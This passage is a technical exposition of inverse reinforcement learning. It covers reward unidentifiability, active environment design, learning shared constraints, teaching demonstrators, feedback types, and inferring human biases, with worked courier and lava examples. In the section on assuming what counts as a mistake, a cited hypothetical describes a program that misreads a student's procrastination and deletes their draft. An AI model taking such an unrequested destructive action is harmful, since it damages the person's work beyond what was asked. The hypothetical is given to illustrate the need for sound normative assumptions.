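However, no matter how many settings the demonstrations cover, they can't identify the reward if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent, such as the weather. Economists call this an *exogenous variable*. Suppose we add a bonus of 100 to the reward whenever the wind blows from the north. No action affects the wind, so every action has the same chance of earning the bonus later, and the demonstrator's choices stay the same. This holds in every setting where the agent can't influence the wind.

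For most predictions, this ambiguity is harmless. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether demonstrations in some settings are enough to predict behaviour in a new one. They are enough if adding a demonstrator in the new setting would not narrow the set of feasible rewards. They applied the test to a windy grid with 400 states, where demonstrators under four wind patterns did not identify the reward, but any reward that fitted all four led to the right policy under a new pattern. They found something similar in a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity was exogenous. The rank was 552 instead of the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet demonstrations under two levels of productivity risk were enough to predict behaviour under a third that was at least 15 times as high. The ambiguity would matter if somebody gave the learned reward to a machine that could control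 the exogenous variable, such as a robot with access to the thermostat.

Restricting the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity altogether. The firm's true reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. When the observer knew this, two settings were enough to identify all three weights exactly. The observer could also rule out an added constant, because no combination of those three quantities is the same in every state.

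### An experimenter who designs the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how few environments an observer needs to identify a reward if the observer can choose them. They assume that the demonstrator is strictly optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. They distinguish *experimental* ambiguity, which a suitable environment removes, from *representational* ambiguity, which remains in every environment. Representational ambiguity covers the reward's scale, an additive constant, and the possibility that the reward is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour.

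If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, a short procedure removes all the experimental ambiguity. The experimenter pairs up the n states and lets the demonstrator choose between the two in each pair. One experiment can test every pair at once and halve the number of candidates for the best state, so the experimenter can find it in about log₂ n experiments. The same method finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the experimenter then lets the demonstrator choose between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If the demonstrator prefers to stay, the next experiment offers better odds of reaching the best state; otherwise, it offers worse odds. Each experiment halves the range in which the state's reward can lie, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

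The number of experiments therefore grows only as log(n/ε), where ε is the error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, it takes about 21: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to place the others. This efficiency depends on the demonstrator always choosing optimally, because one mistake would send the search in the wrong direction. It also requires control that few experimenters have, such as the ability to let a mouse jump from any part of a maze to any other.

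Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for experimenters with a limited set of environments. At each step, it chooses the environment that would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards if the demonstrator responded in the least informative way. They prove that this rule eliminates almost as much as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

The greedy rule was tested in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only add and remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward was above 5, even for the best of many mazes and settings. After 25 mazes, it was 0.97 for the better of two random strategies and 0.27 for the greedy rule. An error of 0.97 could still make a square worth 1 look almost worthless. The experimenter saw the demonstrator's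 whole policy in each maze, which real trajectories rarely provide.

### Spending a limited number of demonstrations

The volume of the remaining set of candidates is a convenient measure of progress, but some of those candidates may differ only in ways that never affect a decision. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose environments by how well the learned reward will work across a given set of environments. They assume a soft-optimal demonstrator whose reward is a weighted sum of known features.

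Their program first visits every environment to get a rough estimate. Then, for each environment and each combination of weights, it divides how much a new demonstration would reveal about that combination by how much earlier demonstrations have revealed. It picks the environment with the largest ratio. The ratio also limits how badly the current reward could perform in that environment, so the program collects demonstrations where its estimate is most likely to fail.

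They prove that the performance lost in the worst environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of how many environments are available. The proof applies only after a number of initial rounds that grows with the number of environments, but far fewer were enough in the experiments. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. One alternative came from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also chooses environments but does not provide such guarantees.

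Sometimes the observer has only one environment and also doesn't know what actions do in it. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a program that explores such an environment and sees what the expert would do in each state it reaches. The next table gives the number of samples each strategy needed to learn a policy that fell short of the best one by less than 40 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies.

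| Environment | Can sample any state | Explores at random | Explores where most uncertain | Explores to reduce relevant uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Small grid | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

On the four paths, seeking out the most uncertain places did worse than random exploration because it used samples on places that no good policy would visit. The strategy in the last column estimates how much each exploration would reduce the uncertainty, and considers only policies that might still be optimal. On the small grid, random exploration already covered everything, and planning did not help. Being able to start in any state reduced the number of samples needed far more than better exploration did, so an experimenter who can start the demonstrator in any state should use that option.

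These samples only help the program estimate the feasible set of one environment. Even perfect exploration of the two rooms at a single discount factor would not separate the flat and lopsided rewards.

### Many tasks under one ban

To identify constraints, the observer can change the goal without changing the environment. If the courier's next delivery is to a building behind the library, for example, going the long way round is good evidence that the library is forbidden. When lava lies on the long route to one goal and on the short route to another, one trip to the second goal that avoids the lava gives as much evidence that lava is forbidden as about 860 such trips to the first.

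Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) built a learning method on this idea in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. The observer knows the reward for each task and assumes that all the tasks share one constraint. For each task, the method trains a policy that maximises the reward under the current constraint. It then adjusts the constraint to penalise whatever these policies do that the experts did not, and repeats. If an expert visited a place in any one task, that is evidence against a ban on that place in every task.

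They tested it with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one violated the hidden constraint. The experts demonstrated ten tasks, walking from two starting areas on the left to different cells on the right. A constraint learned from one task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then taking their average or maximum also failed. Trained on all ten tasks together, the program approximately recovered the maze and matched the experts' performance and safety.

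Separate learning fails because each program learns from only one expert's route and tends to ban most of the cells outside it. Taking the maximum keeps every false ban. Averaging can also keep a false ban on a cell that only one expert visited, since nine of the ten programs may have banned it.

Ten tasks were enough for this maze, but guaranteeing that the learned constraint is the true one takes many more. Kim and colleagues prove that the constraint is identifiable up to scale if the observer has as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs. The constraint must also reduce the reward each expert can earn, and no expert's pattern of visits may be a mixture of the others'. A grid of 64 tiles with four moves would need 256 such policies. They argue that identifying the true constraint is an unnecessarily strict goal, because a robot needs the constraint to be right only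 in places where its tasks might lead it. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, fewer tasks are enough to guarantee that the robot will be about as safe as the experts on average. The guarantee would not cover a household robot that learned from kitchen tasks and then had to work in the garage.

Even with more goals, safe demonstrations are limited in what they can reveal about the interior of a forbidden region or about states where failure is inevitable.

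### Demonstrators who mean to teach

So far the demonstrator has simply been doing the task. A demonstrator who knows that somebody is learning from the trip may behave differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this in two stages. They first calculate what an observer would infer from each trajectory if the demonstrator were only doing the task. The teacher then prefers trajectories that lead this observer to the true reward:

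$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid \xi)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\xi'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid \xi')^{\alpha}}$$

Here P_observe(R|ξ) is the observer's probability for reward R after seeing trajectory ξ, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest trajectories. The same principle explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, which might suggest that only 2 counts.

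Two experiments with about 60 people each supported the model. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one if a partner could learn its location from their path. For two of the goals, one path was less likely to be mistaken for a path to a different goal. Participants whose bonus depended on a partner chose it on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal. They chose it more often even though reaching the goal would have revealed its location anyway.

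The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Some colours were safe, and each step on the others lost two points. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it wandered through several kinds of safe tile, stayed on them when plain white tiles were available, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program learned more from the people showing the task, even though it was designed as if everyone was just doing it.

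In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled teaching as a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person's best strategy may be to give up some reward early on to teach the robot something useful for later. In their grid simulations, a robot performed better when it learned from these instructive demonstrations than when it learned from an expert who ignored it.

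Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary demonstrator, or the reverse, can lead to large errors. Suppose a plain route takes 4 steps, while another takes 6 and crosses an orange tile. The tile is either harmless or as bad as two extra steps. The demonstrator has λ = 1, and the teacher has α = 1 and chooses each trip separately. The table shows how far each observation should shift the odds.

| Observation | If the demonstrator is doing the task | If the demonstrator is teaching |
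|---|---|---|
| One trip on the plain route | 1.1 to 1 that orange is bad | 2.3 to 1 that orange is bad |
| Five trips on the plain route | 1.7 to 1 that orange is bad | 61 to 1 that orange is bad |
| One trip across the orange tile | 6.6 to 1 that orange is harmless | 3.3 to 1 that orange is harmless |

A teacher would probably have walked on a harmless orange tile to show that it was harmless, so a teacher's staying off it is evidence that the tile is forbidden. Someone in a hurry would take the quickest route, which avoids the tile, whether or not it was forbidden. An observer who mistakes that person for a teacher will therefore infer a ban when the person was only saving time.

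The opposite mistake is to treat a lesson as ordinary behaviour. A teacher who loops across orange tiles to show that they are safe may appear to prefer them. If a teacher takes a detour, a program that treats every path more efficient than the demonstrated one as forbidden, like those of Chou and colleagues, would conclude that the direct route breaks a rule. The simplest precaution is to tell demonstrators whether to teach or to do the task as they normally would, and to record that instruction with the data.

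### What other kinds of evidence remove

The observer can also use feedback other than demonstrations. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes each piece of feedback by the set of rewards consistent with it. To combine several pieces, the observer takes the overlap of their sets, as with several environments. The next table applies this idea to five common kinds of feedback.

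| Evidence | What it tells the observer | What it can settle about lava | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled violation | This path breaks a rule | That a ban exists, not just a penalty | Which part of the path broke the rule |
| Comparison | This path is at least as good as that one | A lower or upper limit on the penalty | Whether a high penalty is really a ban |
| Correction | The changed path is better than the robot's plan | That avoiding lava may justify a change | Which of the changes mattered |
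| Stop signal | Stopping is better than continuing | That something ahead is bad | What it is, and what to do instead |
| Instruction | The rule, in words | That lava is forbidden, even where there is none | What counts as lava, and any exceptions |

Comparisons can remove ambiguity that demonstrations in one environment cannot. Suppose a person in the two-room example compares a one-step clip of staying in the left room with a one-step clip of moving to the right. Under the lopsided reward, the second clip earns 9 more, and in the usual model of noisy comparisons the person would choose it 99.99 per cent of the time. Under the flat reward, the two clips earn the same, and the person would choose the second half the time. The comparison separates the two rewards only if the person judges each clip by what happens within it. Someone who also considers what could happen after the clip ends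 will value the left room for its future rewards, and their choices will no longer distinguish the two rewards.

Labels can distinguish a car that has crashed from one that can no longer avoid crashing, which safe demonstrations cannot do. But labels aren't always worth collecting. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, trained safety filters for four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor. Filters trained with labels inferred from demonstrations did about as well as those trained with the true labels. The method requires demonstrations that cover most of the safe states and knowledge of how the expert would act if safety were no concern. If the expert departs from that behaviour for a reason other than safety, the filter becomes too cautious.

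People give corrections and stop signals in the situations the robot gets into, including states no demonstrator would visit. The lack of a signal is weaker evidence, because a person who doesn't press the stop button as a robot approaches lava may approve or may not be looking.

### Choosing the next query

A simple procedure brings these options together:

1. List the remaining candidates and give each a probability.
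2. For every query available, calculate what each candidate predicts. Discard any query for which they all predict the same response.
3. Estimate how much each remaining query would reduce the uncertainty on average, and weigh this against its cost.
4. Make the best query, update the probabilities and repeat until the remaining candidates recommend the same behaviour wherever the robot will be used.

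The average reduction in the third step is the *expected information gain*, usually measured in bits. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to choose which demonstrations to request in a grid with mud, water and lava. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures information about whether the learned policy is good enough. It proves a bound on the number of demonstrations needed, even when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

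In the lava example, suppose the observer considers three tasks equally likely: no ban (A), a ban (B), and a penalty equal to 10 extra steps for each crossing (C). The demonstrator again has λ = 1. Identifying the task takes 1.58 bits.

| Query | Crosses lava under A | Under B | Under C | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration without lava | – | – | – | 0 bits |
| Clear route of 4 steps, lava route of 10 | 0.25% | 0% | almost 0% | 0.001 bits |
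| Lava route of 4 steps, detour of 6 | 88% | 0% | 0.03% | 0.70 bits |
| Lava route of 4 steps, detour of 20 | almost 100% | 0% | 99.75% | 0.91 bits |
| Asking "Is crossing lava ever allowed?" | – | – | – | 0.92 bits |

The question looks best if people answer it correctly, and it works even where there is no lava. If they answer wrongly one time in ten, its value falls to 0.48 bits, and the demonstration with the 20-step detour is the better choice unless it costs much more.

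If the demonstrator takes the long detour, that single trip favours the ban over the penalty by about 400 to 1. With the 6-step detour, the observer would have needed about 8,900 trips to reach even 20 to 1. If the demonstrator crosses the lava instead, that rules out the ban, and the 6-step detour is then the right query for separating A from C.

A penalty of 30 steps would still fit a demonstrator who took the 20-step detour. If the robot will never face a detour longer than 20 steps, the observer can stop collecting evidence, because the robot should avoid the lava under either task. If the robot might face a longer detour, the observer should arrange a demonstration with one or ask the demonstrator.

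## Allowing for a demonstrator whose reasoning is unknown

In every inference so far, the observer knew the courier's behavioural model, whether optimal, soft-optimal or deliberately teaching, and had to work out only what the courier wanted. Real people procrastinate, misjudge how long a job will take and keep to routines that no longer serve them. An observer who doesn't know how the demonstrator's wants lead to actions has to infer both the wants and that process from the same recordings.

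*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models the demonstrator's reasoning as a *planner*, a function p that takes any reward R and returns a policy. The planner covers the demonstrator's biases and limitations as well as its skill. The observer knows the policy π exactly and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

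### One courier, four explanations

Suppose the courier always crosses the lawn to the depot. At least four pairs are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward | Why the courier crosses the lawn | How to help this courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward | 10 for reaching the depot | The lawn is worth 9, the arcade 8.1 | Get the parcels there sooner |
| Minimises the reward | −10 for reaching the depot | The lawn is worth −9, the arcade −8.1 | Keep the courier away from the depot |
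| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Habit | Nothing makes any difference |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the courier makes, 0 for any other | Riding onto the lawn earns 1 at once | Keep the courier to the usual moves |

The second courier dreads the depot and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. The third has no wants at all.

Any other reward also fits π, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and returns π. If the observer allows every planner, the feasible set therefore contains every reward. This ambiguity is worse than what remains under a known model. The rewards that fit a soft-optimal demonstrator all rank policies in the same order, whereas the rewards in the first two rows of the table rank them in opposite orders.

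Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much a helper could lose because of this. Whatever the helper does, some reward makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. Suppose the helper must open one of two doors for somebody. One door is worth 1 and the other −1, but the helper doesn't know which. If it picks a door, it could lose 2 relative to the right choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever door is better, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

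Watching the courier in more environments doesn't help. If somebody fences off the far side of the lawn again, the minimising courier gets 0 on the lawn and −8.1 through the arcade, so it takes the arcade, as the maximising courier does. The third courier may habitually cross the lawn unless there is a fence. In general, we can treat any collection of environments as one large environment whose state records which of them the courier is in. The courier has a single policy for this large environment, so the same argument applies.

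### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The observer might use a description-length prior to rule out explanations that seem contrived, such as a courier who dreads the depot but always takes the quickest route there. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by K(p, R), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. They show that the contrived pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

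For the courier with fixed habits, the proof goes as follows:

1. Start with the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R).
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R, which gives the policy π.
3. Add an instruction to build a planner that returns π whatever the reward, and pair it with a reward of zero.

The added instructions are the same for every demonstrator. If they take at most c bits, then

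$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

where p_π is the planner that always returns π. This holds for every compatible pair, so none can be more than c bits simpler than the pair with fixed habits. The fourth row of the table needs a similarly short addition, which defines a reward of 1 whenever an action matches π. For the second row, the program only has to negate both the planner and the reward, and the two negations cancel.

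The proof also explains why a simplicity prior gains little from more environments. A list of the courier's habits gets longer with each new environment, but a program can generate those habits without a list by calculating what somebody who wanted to reach the depot would do. The program therefore contains the sensible explanation as a component, even though the courier has no wants in the pair it produces.

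For simplicity to favour the contrived pairs, the sensible pair must also be well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one view of rationality takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain, which makes the program longer.

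### What the theorem assumes

As with any description-length prior, the result depends on the language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be small. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, but the operations they need take only a few lines in most ordinary languages.

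A few extra lines can greatly reduce a program's probability, because each extra bit halves it under the usual simplicity prior. If c were 50 bits and the sensible pair were the simplest, it could be 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) times as probable as the pair with fixed habits. A pair can therefore be "nearly as simple" and still be far less probable. Whether a simplicity prior would favour fixed habits depends on the conjecture, because the sensible pair is less probable only if describing a person's actual biases takes more bits than the added instructions.

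The minimising courier doesn't depend on the conjecture in the same way. Changing "maximise" to "minimise" and 10 to −10 leaves the program about the same length, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either version. With a more complicated planner, the two versions still differ in length by at most two negations, and either could be the shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of complexity. Counting the program's running time as well as its length leaves the same problem, at least if the planner can read the program that defines the reward. Measuring only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and measuring only the planner's favours a planner that maximises immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the last two couriers in the table, but it would not distinguish the courier who dreads the depot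 from the sensible one, because negating both the planner and the reward barely changes the complexity of either. It would also allow other contrived pairs that divide the complexity more evenly.

### Assuming what counts as a mistake

The observer therefore needs assumptions about which rewards a person is likely to have or which acts count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and observations alone can't supply them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share many of them.

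*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would conclude that the student underestimated the work. A program that instead attributed the behaviour to an excessive taste for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

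The observer can make the modest assumption that the demonstrator is reasonably good at getting what it wants. This rules out the courier who dreads the depot, but not the other contrived pairs. A courier with fixed habits and a reward of zero can't do badly, and a courier who earns 1 for each usual move and always takes that move does as well as possible. The remaining ambiguity exists even when the observer knows that the demonstrator is optimal, and the earlier methods for reducing it apply again.

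The observer could also look at how the demonstrator reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards beat every hand he could hold except one, but he has been betting very confidently. She stays in. Perhaps she wants the money and judged from the cards that she would win. Perhaps she wants Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judged from his confidence that he would. These opposite rewards lead to the same decision. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to know what each variable in the program stood for, which is much harder to work out for the parts of a brain.

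### Learning the bias first

An observer who knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks can use those tasks to learn how the demonstrator plans. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators in a grid. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some were easily tempted by a small reward on the way to a larger one. They first trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's policy in tasks with known rewards. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the reward for each new task until the predicted policy matched the observed one. This method assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way in both sets of tasks, which may not be true of people with special habits for particular jobs.

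Another version, without known rewards, learned the planner and the rewards together but kept the planner close to optimal. Without that restriction, it could have learned a planner that minimises the opposite reward.

In the experiments, learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall, even when the observer knew the rewards for some of the tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, programs will need to combine learning with existing knowledge of human biases. Their networks date from 2019. A more accurate one would reduce the loss from approximation, but the method would still need tasks with known rewards or an assumption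 that the demonstrator is competent.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much existing knowledge of biases helps an observer infer rewards. They simulated demonstrators with different biases and calculated the probability an observer would assign to the true reward. They used simulations because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. An experimenter who inferred people's rewards using a wrong theory of their biases could test a program against those rewards and never notice the error.

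They found that an observer who treats a biased person as merely noisy can do worse than one who ignores the behaviour and keeps the prior. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one who assumed noise. One who knew the bias exactly could even learn more than from a rational demonstrator. In their driving example, a rational driver stays behind another car whether or not they like speed, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't.

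The researchers found the same effect when they compared eight biases in small random environments, with 30 moves to observe. Seven of the eight revealed more than rational behaviour did, each at some strength, and optimism revealed the most. At other strengths the same biases revealed less than rational behaviour did, so the result gives no general reason to prefer biased demonstrators.

### How an error in the model spreads

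Overestimating how reliably people choose is a common error. Suppose an observer is deciding whether a courier prefers the lawn by 0.9 or the arcade by 0.9. The courier prefers the lawn, but with λ = 1 it takes the arcade on 29 per cent of trips. After one such trip, an observer who uses the correct λ favours the wrong answer by 2.5 to 1, whereas one who overestimates the courier's reliability by assuming λ = 0.1 favours it by about 8,100 to 1.

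*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) also reports, from simulations and a study with real people, that overestimating people's rationality could make the inferred reward much less accurate. Fitting the rationality level to data separately for each kind of feedback improved the inferred reward, even when people had systematic biases that the noisy model did not describe. Separate fits make sense because giving a demonstration may be much harder than comparing two options, and therefore noisier.

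Skalse and Abate derive conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. To see what such a condition requires, let g be the demonstrator's true behavioural model and f the one the observer assumes. The observer sees the policy g(R) and returns some reward R′ for which f(R′) is the same policy. If the observer only needs to rank policies, the error is harmless when

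$$f(R') = g(R) \;\Longrightarrow\; R' \text{ and } R \text{ rank all policies in the same order}$$

A wrong λ passes this test because, apart from shaping, it only rescales the inferred rewards. This holds only if the observer has not already fixed the scale of the reward. In the lava example, the observer had fixed the penalty for each step in advance, so a wrong λ produced strong evidence for a ban that might not exist.

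A wrong discount factor can fail the test. Suppose a short-sighted hiker, with γ = 0.8, chooses between a café worth 3 immediately and a viewpoint worth 10 after ten steps. The viewpoint's discounted value is only 1.07, so at λ = 1 the hiker picks the café 87 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the café's value but assumes γ = 0.99 will conclude that the viewpoint is worth about 1.2 instead of 10. A guide who relied on that estimate and could drive the hiker straight to either place would choose the café, even though the viewpoint is worth more.

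Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can matter, because shaping depends on it. A soft-optimal demonstrator's reward may contain a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which doesn't affect its choices. An observer who assumes a different discount factor γ′ subtracts γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, leaving an error of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). The potential Φ can be arbitrarily large, so without a limit on the rewards, this error can be large however close γ′ is to γ.

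### When the observer has left out a feature

The observer can also go wrong by leaving out something the demonstrator cares about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's possible rewards were weighted sums of three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

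The robot estimated its own confidence, β, along with the weights. β is the inverse of λ, and the weights are scaled to a fixed length so that a change in their size can't offset a change in β. If some combination of weights explains a demonstration well, β is high. Otherwise, the person's movements look almost random under every combination, so β is low and the robot learns little from them.

When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. The researchers then asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for this distance, and its confidence was rightly low for every combination of weights.

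The method failed when the researchers repeated this second task with the participants in a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop. From these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took a shorter path around their bodies, which left the robot unsure. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, but it still inferred that the person probably cared about the laptop.

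A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the observer has included the right features. If two features always rise and fall together in the demonstrations, either one explains the behavior equally well. Here, some participants happened to take the shorter path, which separated the two features. Moving the laptop would have separated them deliberately. Adding features to the robot's list makes the list more likely to include the right one, but Bobu and colleagues warn that it also makes a wrong explanation more likely to fit.

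Confidence can also be low when the robot has the right feature but its formula for that feature doesn't match what people mean by it. When the participants had to keep the cup close to the table, the best motion under the robot's formula was to lower the cup at once and then move it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot had trouble recognising the feature from a single demonstration. With all 12 demonstrations, it found the right weights.

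Estimating confidence can still help when the robot lacks the right feature. In a further experiment, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. When they corrected something that wasn't among the robot's features, a robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every push as informative. The two did about equally well when they had the right feature.

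### Separating preferences from beliefs

Economists meet the same problem when they don't know what people believe. Suppose the courier wrongly thinks that the far side of the lawn is locked on one day in five, and that a trip across it on those days would earn nothing. The lawn then seems worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, compared with 8.1 for the arcade, so at λ = 1 the courier crosses the lawn on only 29 per cent of trips. An observer who assumes that the courier knows the lawn is always open will infer that the courier likes the arcade, and that this adds 1.8 to its value. Telling the courier the truth would distinguish the two explanations, because a courier with the false belief would start crossing the lawn on 71 per cent of trips, while one who likes the arcade would still cross it on 29 per cent.

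In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust treat the discount factor, the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs as three unknowns that together produce a single policy. Including beliefs makes the ambiguity much greater. On the 64-tile grid, the policy already left 64 of the reward's 256 numbers free, and beliefs about where each move leads could add 16,128 more unknowns.

Econometricians usually remove the extra unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs from what happens after each action. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that methods that never estimate the transition probabilities still make it implicitly. These methods learn from the outcomes that followed each action, which may differ from what the person expected.

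An observer who knows the reward can sometimes infer the demonstrator's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Axel Anderson and colleagues. The researchers reasonably assumed that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how players thought the direction of each serve affected their chances. They concluded that players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. If the researchers had assumed accurate beliefs and left the reward open, the same choices could have suggested odd preferences about where to serve.

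People may also choose poorly because their attention is limited. William Hoiles and colleagues modelled YouTube commenters as weighing rewards against the effort of acquiring information, and inferred both the rewards and the effort. But Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether they choose badly because they can't optimise or because they hold irrational beliefs.

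### Several imperfect demonstrators

The observer may be able to say how bad a demonstrator is without being able to say why. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use only an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its limit under that reward:

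$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_k, r) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Suppose one courier always crosses the lawn and another always takes the arcade, and the observer assumes that each loses at most 1 per trip compared with the best route. The first courier's choice implies that the arcade is worth at most 1 more than the lawn, and the second's implies that the lawn is worth at most 1 more than the arcade. The two routes therefore differ in value by at most 1, even though neither courier is assumed to be optimal.

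Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. Under a further condition, the set can become accurate even when every demonstrator is poor, as long as their strengths cover enough of the task. The limit declared for each demonstrator must also be tight, because a demonstrator that performs much better than its limit rules out few rewards.

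The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Demonstrators either each knew about one more portal than the last or each knew about only one. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by the learned reward, so 0 is ideal.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
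| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method pools the demonstrations and assigns reward to whatever is common in them. When each demonstrator knows a different portal, 19 of the 20 walk past any given portal, so the pooled data make portals look hardly worth using. The feasible-set method allows for the possibility that those 19 are wrong to walk past it.

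Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. They measured how often the learned model preferred a correct response to one with at most one error. The rate rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than chance.

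A limit on suboptimality is itself a normative assumption. A tight enough limit rules out a courier who does the opposite of what it wants, but a constant reward satisfies any limit. Kim and colleagues deal with this by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be worse, such as the language model before fine-tuning.

The observer also has to set the limits well, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose leaves many wrong rewards. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on a validation test. To design that test, the observer must already know something about what the demonstrators were trying to do.

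## Deciding what the learned objective can be used for

An observer who only wants to copy the demonstrator in the same environment doesn't need to know which candidate in the feasible set is true.

Other uses require the candidates to agree about more:

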